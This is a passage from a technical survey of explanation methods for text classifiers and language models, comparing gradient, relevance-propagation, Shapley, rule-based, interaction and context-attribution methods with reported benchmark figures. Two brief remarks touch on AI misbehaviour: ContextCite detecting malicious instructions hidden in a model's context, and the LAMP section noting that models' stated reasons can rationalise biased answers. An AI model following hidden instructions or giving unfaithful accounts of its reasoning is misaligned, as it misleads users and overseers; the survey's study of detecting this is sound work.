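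It is less clear that the improvement came from staying near real words. When Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, DIG kept most of its advantage over integrated gradients on the IMDb reviews. Hiding the top-ranked fifth of the words lowered the log of the predicted class's probability by 0.83 with random anchors, 0.88 with the best version of DIG and 0.45 with integrated gradients. Across the nine combinations, the average correlation between this measure and distance from real words was only 0.32.

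### The baseline mattered more than the path

DIG's experiments used the padding token as the baseline. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, repeated them with the mask token, which BERT-like models are trained to treat as a missing word. The table shows how much the predicted class's probability fell on SST-2 after removing the top-ranked fifth of the words (larger drops are better).

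| Model | Baseline | Integrated gradients | DIG | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Padding | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
| DistilBERT | Mask | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | Padding | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 |
| RoBERTa | Mask | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT | Padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| BERT | Mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

On this measure, DIG beat integrated gradients in all nine combinations of model and dataset with the padding baseline, but lost in all nine with the mask baseline. Enguehard concludes that the gaps between words in the embedding space may not matter much for explanations. The log-odds results support this conclusion but are harder to compare, because they also changed for gradient times input, which has no baseline. Enguehard must therefore have changed the test itself, presumably by hiding words with the mask token.

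Sinha Roy and Kundu tried to fix the approach with UDIG, which spaces points evenly along the straight line and moves each one to a nearby word. They reported that it beat integrated gradients and DIG on most measures. But UDIG used the mask baseline, while their SST-2 figures for integrated gradients match those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. UDIG's drop in probability for DistilBERT was 0.389, below the 0.445 that Enguehard got from plain integrated gradients with the mask. UDIG's scores also did not add up as they should, with median errors of 15% to 31%.

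Enguehard's own method, shown in the last column, moves one word at a time from the mask to its real vector and leaves the rest of the text intact. It was usually the best of the three and was much less sensitive to the baseline. Completeness now applies to each word separately. If $x_{i \to \text{mask}}$ is the text with word $i$ masked, the word's score before rescaling is

$$f(x) - f(x_{i \to \text{mask}}).$$

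Anyone can calculate this without gradients by masking one word and running the classifier again. Enguehard's method, the best-performing gradient method in these tests, used integrals with 50 points per word and took about five days to explain 2,000 IMDb reviews with BERT. A black-box method making one extra query per word would have produced the same ranking faster, apart from numerical error.

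### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k z_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight in neuron $j$, and $R_j$ is that neuron's relevance. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small amounts absorbed by constant terms. For the averaging classifier, word $t$ gets a relevance of $u \cdot e_t / T$, the same as with gradient times input, so the comparison is again with the zero vector.

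Transformers complicate this because attention multiplies each word's share of attention by its value, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats some parts of the computation, including the attention shares, as constants. In the one-layer model, each word's relevance is then $\alpha_t W v_t$, the term that LIME's formula and the gradient have in common. For "the good film", "good" gets the whole score of 1 and the other words get 0, so the explanation omits the attention that "the" takes away from "good".

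A later variant, AttnLRP, divides relevance equally between the attention shares and the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that its results can depend on the order of a calculation. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients would give the same answer both times because the function is the same.

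You et al. also compared these methods with the effect of removing one token at a time from BERT's input. The table shows the average correlations.

| Method | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relevance propagation with constant attention | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The version that ignores changes in attention came closest, even though it leaves out part of the computation. The result for integrated gradients is surprisingly poor, since the two measures would agree perfectly on an averaging classifier. You et al. rescaled every explanation to add up to one. If they divided by the sum, they would have reversed the ranking in any explanation with a negative sum, which could account for some of the gap.

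*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used a task with a known answer. Language models chose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the researchers checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, counting only sentences where the model chose correctly. The table gives results for the smaller model tested from each family.

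| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation with constant attention | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradient norm | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

Gradient times input gives sensible results on the toy classifier but did no better than chance on GPT-2. The gradient norm matched the best method on BERT but was close to chance on Llama. On GPT-2, a related method called ALTI-Logit did best, at 86.7%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between model families with similar components, so a method that works on one transformer may not work on another.

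They left out integrated gradients because users who don't already know the correct answer have no criterion for choosing its baseline. Relevance propagation needs no baseline, but users still have to choose its rules. Arras and colleagues proved that both versions in the table are equivalent to gradient times input on a network whose steps have been modified slightly without changing its outputs. The large differences in the table therefore come from how each method treats attention and the other non-linear steps.

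### Learning a mask for the embeddings

*What You Read is What You Classify* trains a separate explainer network to learn which tokens matter. The network gives each token a number between 0 and 1 and, as in MASE, multiplies the token's whole embedding by that number. Because the numbers are continuous, gradients can flow back through the frozen classifier and adjust the explainer.

Training rewards masks that select text from which the classifier can find the right category, while the remaining text leaves it as uncertain as possible. It also penalises masks that select too much of the input or change often between neighbouring tokens. The masks therefore select a few continuous stretches rather than scattered words.

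The test used DNA instead of text. The classifier assigned 1,500-letter sequences, represented as six-letter tokens, to biological groups. The percentages are accuracies averaged over the groups, so rare groups count as much as common ones.

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| Masked | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Inverted mask | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
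| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |
| Inverted, rounded mask | 44.9% | 26.2% | 4.9% |

The classifier kept nearly all of its accuracy on the masked sequences, but the masks hid little. Their average value was 0.73, so the inverted masks averaged only 0.27. Some of the accuracy gap between the two would appear even with random masks, which the test did not include. Rounding the masks lowered phylum accuracy from 95.5% to 52.6%, so the classifier was still using tokens that the masks had only partly hidden, which a reader who saw just the highlighted stretches would miss.

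The method's advantage is speed. Training the explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes, after which it produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each level of classification, so the method would take less time overall, including training, after about 2,200 explanations. The paper describes the masks as much easier to read than LIME's output, but shows only one example of that output. It also says the method should extend easily to text, but does not test this.

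### Use in 2025 and 2026

Gradient methods remain in wide use, but researchers disagree about how well integrated gradients work on large language models. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies, for language models and for models that also take images as input. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that integrating from a zero baseline was slower and gave worse explanations, because much of the path lay outside the region the model had learned to handle.

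*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a reason why the zero baseline fails. Its model learns by filling in masked tokens at every position, so the mask symbol comes to represent missing information. Models trained to predict the next token have no such symbol and never learn to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. Researchers often use padding anyway. For example, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaced the user's text with padding tokens, or with the end-of-text token if a model had no padding token, and used only eight points on the path.

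Gradient times input is also used in research on models' internal components, where it is called attribution patching. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that the two are the same method, and that it equals integrated gradients with a single step. A newer technique, RelP, first changes the rules for the backward pass, as relevance propagation does.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists relevance propagation as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. The other, attention rollout, multiplies attention weights across layers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens as a model runs. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), relevance propagation was the most faithful method on every architecture tested, although the inputs were genes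 rather than words. The main practical drawback of relevance propagation is that each type of layer needs its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid the work of writing these rules by following the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps to calculate gradients.

For a classifier built on BERT, the mask token is a reasonable first choice of baseline, and users can check the classifier's output for that baseline before relying on it. A classifier built on a next-token model has no obvious equivalent, so users of integrated gradients still have to decide how to represent a missing word, as they do with LIME.

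## What do later surrogates change?

Later surrogate methods change LIME's weighting, its linear form, the unit of text or the quantity being explained. One removes nothing from the input, but most still delete or mask parts of it, so their explanations still depend on what replaces those parts.

### KernelSHAP

LIME's kernel and bandwidth are chosen by rule of thumb. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead derives a weighting from game theory. It treats the words as players in a team and the classifier's output as the team's payoff, and gives each word its Shapley value, a standard measure of one player's share of a joint payoff.

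To calculate it, start with every word removed and put the words back one at a time, recording how much the output changes as each word returns. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For "not bad" there are two orders:

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.5 → 0.4: −0.1 | 0.4 → 0.9: +0.5 |
| "bad" first | 0.1 → 0.9: +0.8 | 0.5 → 0.1: −0.4 |
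| Average | 0.35 | 0.05 |

With $M$ words, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right],$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of words that don't include word $i$, and $f(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ are kept.

Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression gives the same values, so LIME's machinery can compute them. The regression has no complexity penalty, and a mask that keeps $k$ of the $M$ words gets the weight

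$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the complete text and for the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both. The intercept is therefore the output for the empty text, and the word weights add up to the difference between the two outputs. For "not bad", KernelSHAP gives

$$g = 0.5 + 0.35 \cdot \text{not} + 0.05 \cdot \text{bad}.$$

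KernelSHAP gives the words the same weights as the equal-weight LIME fit, but its intercept is 0.5 instead of 0.275. It returns 0.9 for "not bad", as the classifier does, while the LIME fit returned 0.675. However, its error on "not" and on "bad" is 0.45, twice the LIME fit's. Over all four texts its R-squared is −0.24, so it predicts the classifier's outputs less well than their average would. Being exact on the text the user asked about can make KernelSHAP a poor guide to what happens when words are deleted.

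The two methods agree on the word weights here only because the text is so short. For a text of ten different words, KernelSHAP gives all the copies that keep just one word the same total weight as all the copies that lack just one. LIME's default settings give the first group about 2% of the influence of the second. In terms of $\Delta_j(t)$, the average effect of adding word $j$ to a text that keeps a share $t$ of the other words, the Shapley value is

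$$\phi_j = \int_0^1 \Delta_j(t)\,dt.$$

There is no bandwidth to choose. In a long review where only "not" and "bad" matter, "bad" gets 0.05 regardless of the review's length, while LIME gives it about 0.17 by default. A word the classifier ignores gets exactly zero, which LIME can't guarantee for text.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for these weights is that no others satisfy three conditions. First, the surrogate must match the classifier on the original input. Second, features missing from that input must get no weight. Third, if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, that word's weight must not fall. LIME can violate the first and third conditions.

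However, the proof of uniqueness assumes a rule for turning a mask into an input, and each rule has its own unique set of weights. If an averaging classifier scores "the good film" and each removed word becomes a token with a score of 2, KernelSHAP gives "good" a weight of 0 and the other two words −0.67 each, the same weights as LIME. Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids a replacement token by averaging the classifier's output over inputs that share the unmasked features. Because that average is hard to compute, they approximate it. Their simplest approximation replaces each masked feature with an average value, much as LIME does for images.

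### Anchors

A weight of 0.35 for "not" in one review is a poor guide to the word's effect in another. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the same researchers who introduced LIME, replaces the weights with a rule, which is a short list of words that nearly guarantee the prediction as long as they stay in the text. In the paper's user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately and with less effort with rules than with linear explanations.

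Anchors looks for the shortest list of words, called an anchor, with a precision of at least 0.95. Precision is the share of altered texts that get the original label when the words in the list are kept. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) gives the example of a favourable restaurant review that ends "The service is not bad, prices are fine." The anchor is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97. Its coverage, the share of all reviews that contain the four words, is 12%.

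In the toy example, "not bad" is favourable, while "not" and "bad" are each unfavourable alone. An anchor containing only one of the words has a precision of 0.5, because the other word remains half the time, so the anchor must contain both. This describes the classifier better than LIME's weights of 0.35 and 0.05. But a two-word anchor doesn't always indicate an interaction, because two mildly favourable words that reach the threshold only when added together would produce the same rule.

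Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, ran LIME and Anchors on classifiers simple enough for the right answer to be known. One classifier labels a review favourable if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". LIME gave all three words positive weights, with the largest for "good". Anchors returned only "good", because that word is enough for a favourable label. In another test, a linear classifier gave "good" a large positive weight and "love" a small negative one. LIME reported both words, but Anchors reported only "good", because a word that counts against the prediction doesn't help guarantee it.

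Repetition produced a stranger result. The classifier required both "very" and "good", and the review said that the food was "very very very very good". With four occurrences of "very", the anchor contained both words. With five, "very" disappeared from it. The reason is that Anchors replaces each occurrence separately, with probability 0.5. If only "good" is protected, at least one "very" survives with probability

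$$1 - 0.5^4 = 0.938 \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - 0.5^5 = 0.969,$$

and only the second figure is above 0.95. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together by default, so it gives "very" the same weight either way.

Lopardo and Garreau also compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words from a linear classifier, whose true word ranking they knew. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.67 for restaurant reviews but only 0.22 for IMDb reviews. LIME's overlap was higher, and it took 0.73 seconds per IMDb review, compared with 34 seconds for Anchors. The test favors LIME, since Anchors looks for a sufficient set of words rather than the most important ones. Still, a user who reads an anchor as a list of the most important words will often be wrong.

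Anchors depends on word removal as much as LIME does. The 2018 paper describes replacing words with others that have similar embeddings, but according to Lopardo and colleagues, the official software doesn't offer this. By default it inserts the string "UNK", though it can also use replacements chosen by BERT. Suppose the averaging classifier calls a text favourable when its score is above 0.5, as it is for "the good film", which scores 0.67. If the replacement token scores 0, the anchor is "good". If the token scores 2, every altered text is favourable, so "the" alone works as well as any other anchor. The theory in *A Sea of Words* doesn't address this problem because it covers classifiers that take TF-IDF vectors as input, where inserting an unknown string is the same as removing the word.

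### Interaction terms

Another remedy for "not bad" is to keep the regression and give the pair of words its own term:

$$g = 0.5 - 0.1 \cdot \text{not} - 0.4 \cdot \text{bad} + 0.9 \cdot \text{not} \cdot \text{bad}.$$

This matches the classifier on all four texts, which is expected because four coefficients can reproduce any four numbers. It is also easy to interpret, since each word lowers the score by itself and the two together add 0.9. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible terms. With 100 words there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so methods that try every combination soon become impractical.

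In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) search for the important terms without listing every possible term. In their example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX reports the double negative as a unit. They report that earlier interaction methods handle at most about 20 features and SPEX handles about 1,000.

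SPEX writes the classifier's output as a Fourier transform. For masks, this means giving each word the value $s = +1$ if it is present and $-1$ if it is absent, and multiplying these values within each interaction. For "not bad" the result is

$$f = 0.475 + 0.175\,s_{\text{not}} + 0.025\,s_{\text{bad}} + 0.225\,s_{\text{not}}\,s_{\text{bad}}.$$

The first three terms are the equal-weight LIME fit in different notation. The last term is the error of 0.225 that this fit made on every text. SPEX uses this form because small errors in the classifier's outputs stay small in the coefficients, but can build up in terms such as $0.9 \cdot \text{not} \cdot \text{bad}$.

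The search relies on the assumptions that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves only a few words. It has three steps.

1. SPEX picks eight random sets of words. It builds a mask from each of the 256 possible selections of these sets, by marking the words that belong to an odd number of the selected sets. The outputs on these masks can't separate all $2^n$ interactions. They give only 256 totals, each the sum of many coefficients. But if few coefficients are large, many of the totals contain just one large coefficient.
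2. To find out which interaction it belongs to, SPEX repeats the queries with certain words switched in every mask, from kept to removed or the reverse. The total changes sign if the interaction contains an odd number of the switched words. For "never fails", switching "never" reverses the sign, while switching both words leaves it alone. Switching every word in turn would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 words. SPEX takes its switching patterns from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages sent over noisy lines, and needs about 50.
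3. It does all this with three independent collections of sets. When it identifies a large coefficient in one collection, it subtracts it from the totals in the others, which can leave another coefficient alone in its total.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT on film reviews, and with a small Llama language model on two question-answering collections, HotpotQA and DROP. Their main measure is surrogate fit, which they call faithfulness and calculate as the R-squared on 10,000 random masks per text. On long inputs, SPEX improved on methods without interactions by up to about 20%. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and people have marked the sentences needed to answer them. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods did, and in one context of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked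 sentences.

The last result is weaker evidence for interactions than it looks. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations mark which pieces of text matter, but not which of them work together.

SPEX uses no distance kernel, and a random mask removes about half of the input, so the R-squared measures only how well the surrogate fits the model on half-empty texts. For a text of 1,000 words, nearly every mask keeps between 450 and 550 of them. A second test starts from the complete input and removes the features that the surrogate ranks as most influential. On long inputs, SPEX also outperformed single-feature methods in this test.

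One case study used a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people and pulling a lever may strain the reader's muscles. Asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. That is a reasonable guess, and rewriting the puzzle without a trolley would test it.

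### Fewer queries

SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 features, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number in *ProxySPEX* by using the fact that interactions tend to come in hierarchies. If three words interact strongly, the pairs among them usually do too. When they dropped one feature from each of the strongest interactions in film reviews and captioned images, the smaller interaction was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

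ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees added in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. ProxySPEX then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees, without further queries, and keeps the largest, of which about 200 are enough. Trees suit hierarchies because they are built one split at a time. For "not bad", a split on "not" alone reduces the error, and a further split on "bad" completes the interaction. If the classifier's output depended only on whether exactly one of the two words was present, splitting on either word alone would not reduce the error, and the trees could easily miss the pair.

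Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fit with about a tenth of the queries. Its fit was 15% to 25% better than Lasso's, the sparse linear regression used in the original LIME paper. It ran about three times as fast as SPEX on DistilBERT and five times as fast on an image-captioning model. It still takes a lot of computation, as the tests used between 4,096 and 16,384 masks for a 256-word review.

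These experiments also qualify the earlier results for SPEX. With the same number of masks as ProxySPEX, SPEX was competitive with Lasso only at the larger budgets, and in the removal test it beat Lasso only on film reviews. With a few thousand queries, a plain linear surrogate may be a better choice than SPEX. Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison because its R-squared on random masks was below zero. KernelSHAP's R-squared is also below zero for "not bad".

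SPEX and ProxySPEX replace removed words with a mask symbol, so some of the interactions they report may exist only in texts full of mask symbols.

### Passages in a language model's context

Language models often answer questions from documents supplied with the question, known as the context. A user may want to know which sentences in the context led to a particular statement in the answer. The context may run to thousands of words, and there is no label to explain, so *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted LIME's approach to use sentences as the units and the statement as the target.

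The units are usually sentences. ContextCite removes a random half of them, on average, and computes the probability that the model would give its original answer from the remaining context. The model doesn't write a new answer. If $v$ is the mask, $R$ the answer, $Q$ the question and $C_v$ the shortened context, the surrogate's target is

$$g(v) = \log\frac{p(R \mid C_v, Q)}{1 - p(R \mid C_v, Q)}.$$

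This quantity has no upper or lower limit, unlike a probability, so it suits a linear model. ContextCite fits a Lasso regression to the results and uses the regression's weights as the sentences' scores. To explain one statement instead of the whole answer, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the preceding text.

Lasso works well here because most statements depend on few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 altered contexts were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

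Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. They measured how far the answer's probability fell after they removed the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With only 32 altered contexts, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes both measures as existing standards for the task. Both measures remove text, as ContextCite does, so they mainly check that its surrogate fits.

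The applications provide more independent evidence. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. With only the top-ranked sentences as context, Llama also answered questions better and was better at judging whether its own answers were correct.

ContextCite deletes sentences, although it could replace them with a placeholder. Deleting whole sentences leaves the text grammatical, as it does for classifiers, and a model that processes documents of every length probably handles shorter ones well. But a sentence that begins with "She", for example, can lose its meaning when the sentence before it is deleted. The model may also be able to answer without the context, in which case no sentence gets a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this correct, since the context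 didn't produce the answer.

*Tokengeist* (2026) uses ContextCite to trace influences through long conversations between a user and an AI agent. Each use of ContextCite took 64 passes through the model, while attention-based scores took one. For every model tested, tracing influence back step by step gave better results than applying ContextCite to the whole conversation at once.

### Removing one passage at a time

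The simplest alternative has no surrogate. Leave-one-out attribution removes each passage in turn and records the fall in the log-probability of the original answer. It needs one pass through the model per passage, which is slow for a large model and a long document. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts:

- **Caching.** Two versions of a context are identical up to the removed passage, so the model can reuse its calculations for that part. This should halve the work, and made it about 1.6 times as fast in practice.
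- **Paragraphs first.** With ten paragraphs of five sentences, AttriBoT can score the ten paragraphs, keep the best two and score only their ten sentences. That takes 20 passes instead of 50, and half of them are over a much shorter text. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects.
- **A smaller model.** A model from the same family can stand in for the large one. The scores of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was still 0.88.

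Together these made the calculation more than 300 times as fast, so explaining an answer took about a thirtieth as long as generating it. Liu and colleagues also report that AttriBoT was as accurate as ContextCite with far less computation. However, they measured accuracy by agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite isn't designed to estimate.

The difference matters when passages overlap or depend on each other. Suppose an answer's log-probability is 4 higher when the context contains the necessary facts, and sentences A and B supply them. The last column is for a linear fit with no penalty.

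| What the answer needs | Leave-one-out, A and B | Linear surrogate, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Either sentence | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Both sentences | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |

Leave-one-out misses two sentences that repeat the same fact, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. The linear surrogate detects them, but gives them the same scores as two sentences that are both needed for the answer. An interaction term would separate the two cases, with a coefficient of −4 for sentences that duplicate each other and +4 for sentences that support the answer only together.

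Like ContextCite, AttriBoT relies on deletion. When it uses a smaller stand-in model, its scores describe how deletion affects that smaller model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) continues the work on reducing computation. It studies how many model calls are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score with a guarantee, under an assumption about the model's stability.

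### A surrogate trained once

ContextCite and AttriBoT need the probability of a given answer, but some commercial services return only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) proposed ESCI, a method for such services. ESCI trains one surrogate on many prompts and responses instead of fitting a new one to each.

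The surrogate is an energy-based model, a network that takes sentence embeddings of a prompt and a response and returns a low number if the two belong together and a high number if they don't. The mismatched training examples include responses written by people or other language models, and fragments of prompts paired with fragments of the wrong responses. The fragments proved essential when Rezaee and colleagues tested whether the surrogate could tell the sentence that led to a response from another on the same topic. It was right 57% of the time when it had learned only to recognise the target model's style, and 95% when trained on both kinds of example.

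A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that matter for a given sentence of the response. Training favours short selections that have low energy with that sentence while the rest of the prompt has high energy with it. Once trained, the network makes its selections without querying the language model again.

Rezaee and colleagues compared it with a version of LIME that removes sentences and measures how much the newly generated text deteriorates. The task was to write short biographies from lists of facts. The scores below measure how much better Llama-3.1-8B reproduced a target sentence from the selected facts alone than from all the other facts.

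| Method | Logical entailment | Similarity of meaning | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME on sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME did better than ESCI on all three measures, and did so again with a second model, Gemma-2-9B. Rezaee and colleagues attribute its lead on the last two measures to overlapping words, but LIME also led on entailment, the measure they trust most. Simply matching words between the facts and the output did best on log-likelihood, which suggests this task is too easy to separate good methods from crude ones.

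ESCI's advantage is therefore that it needs fewer queries when there are many prompts to explain. Training took 20,000 queries, while the paper's version of LIME used 1,000 for each prompt, so ESCI uses fewer in total after 20 prompts. But 1,000 queries is a lot for prompts that average 15 sentences. If LIME used 64 per prompt, the number *Tokengeist* used for ContextCite, ESCI would use fewer in total only after about 310 prompts, although a method that has access only to generated text may need more queries than one that has access to probabilities.

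ESCI explains a response without removing anything from the prompt. Training still involves masking, but mostly inside the surrogate, and querying the language model again with shortened prompts is optional. ESCI therefore learns which sentences tend to go together, and these may differ from the ones the language model used. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational rather than causal. In one of their examples, someone asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and adds "Explain like I'm five." For one sentence of the answer, ESCI gave the added instruction a score of 0.82 and the question 0.18. GPT-4o mini, when asked to score the same sentences, gave the instruction 0 and the question 0.70. Neither result settles which sentence the language model relied on, but running the prompt again without the instruction would help.

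### Factors that the model names

A language model can also generate written reasons for its classification. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses these reasons as the features of a surrogate. For a film review, the features might be the quality of the humour and the tone of the criticism. LAMP requires only the model's written replies, unlike concept directions and learned features, which also describe a model in terms of ideas but come from its internal vectors.

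The language model first classifies the text, states a probability, and lists the factors behind its decision with a weight for each. LAMP repeats the request for factors several times and has the model merge the answers into five. It then makes small random changes to the weights and prompts the model for a new probability, given the text, the factors, and the changed weights. LAMP repeats this step many times and fits a linear regression to the resulting weights and probabilities. A large coefficient means that the stated probability changes a lot when the prompt gives that factor more weight.

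LAMP also has a rule for the size of its neighbourhood, which LIME lacks. If $\delta$ is the largest relative change to a weight, Chen and colleagues estimate the surrogate's squared error as

$$\frac{1}{36}\|H\|^2\delta^4 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^d},$$

where $H$ measures how curved the model's response is, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in its answers, $n$ is the number of queries and $d$ is the number of factors. A wide neighbourhood makes the first term large, because a straight line fits a curve badly over a long distance. A narrow one makes the second term large, because noise drowns out the small changes. The error is smallest at

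$$\delta^* = \left(\frac{9d\sigma^2}{n\|H\|^2}\right)^{1/(4+d)},$$

and LAMP discards samples from further away.

Chen and colleagues tested four commercial models on film reviews, on harmless prompts that look harmful, and on hateful text. The average R-squared of the fit ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, so most of the variation in the stated probabilities remained unexplained. The researchers say this is partly because the probabilities hardly change when the model is nearly certain.

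In a more demanding test, a language model rewrote each text to reflect different factor weights, for example by changing "thoroughly uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging". The model under study then gave a probability and new weights for the rewritten text, and LAMP's surrogate predicted the probability from the weights. Its errors were lower than LIME's and usually lower than SHAP's, though SHAP did slightly better in two of the film-review tests. LIME and SHAP were at a disadvantage because neither has a weight for a new word such as "engaging".

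Three gastroenterologists also judged whether the factors in medical cases pointed in the direction they expected. Their agreement with one another was 0.64, and their agreement with the surrogates ranged from 0.46 for Mistral Large to 0.70 for GPT-4.1-mini. Chen and colleagues conclude that the output is at least as valid as the physicians' own judgements. However, two of the four models scored below 0.64, and agreement with experts shows only that an explanation is plausible.

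LAMP removes no words, so it needs no replacement token and creates no broken sentences. It depends instead on the reasons the model gives for its prediction. Suppose a model rates a film highly because of the director's name, but lists the plot and the acting as its reasons. If LAMP tells it to give the acting more weight, the model may well raise its probability because it is following the instruction. The surrogate would then have a large coefficient for acting and none for the name. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' stated reasons can rationalise biased answers, and they state that they do not test whether the factors are causally correct. Deleting the director's name from the review would test that explanation more directly.

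## How well do these explanations hold up in tests?

Researchers test explanations for stability, faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness, and a method can do well on one of these and badly on another. The tests matter because methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* shows that, for one film review classified by BERT, the gradient norm ranked "eastwood" as the most important word and LIME ranked it as the least important. A developer can't tell from these two results whether the classifier reacts to particular names.

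### Repeating the explanation

LIME masks words at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured this variation. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on three collections of texts, then used ELI5's version of LIME to explain the same documents with between 1,000 and 7,000 altered copies of each. They compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000 copies.

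| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-bias classification | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDb film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

Explanations for the film reviews varied the most between runs on the same text and classifier, especially with fewer than 4,000 copies. Even with 4,500 copies, only 82% to 83% of a review's top five words stayed in the top five on a repeat run.

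Mardaoui and Garreau had found tightly clustered weights in 100 runs on a Yelp review, but they used small trees and linear models. Burger and colleagues leave open why LIME is less stable on transformers. Part of the answer is probably statistical. If a linear surrogate fitted the classifier exactly, every sufficiently large sample of masks would give the same weights, so the random error must come from the part of the output that the surrogate can't reproduce. If this misfit has a standard deviation of $s$ and LIME keeps each word about half the time, the random error in a word's weight is roughly

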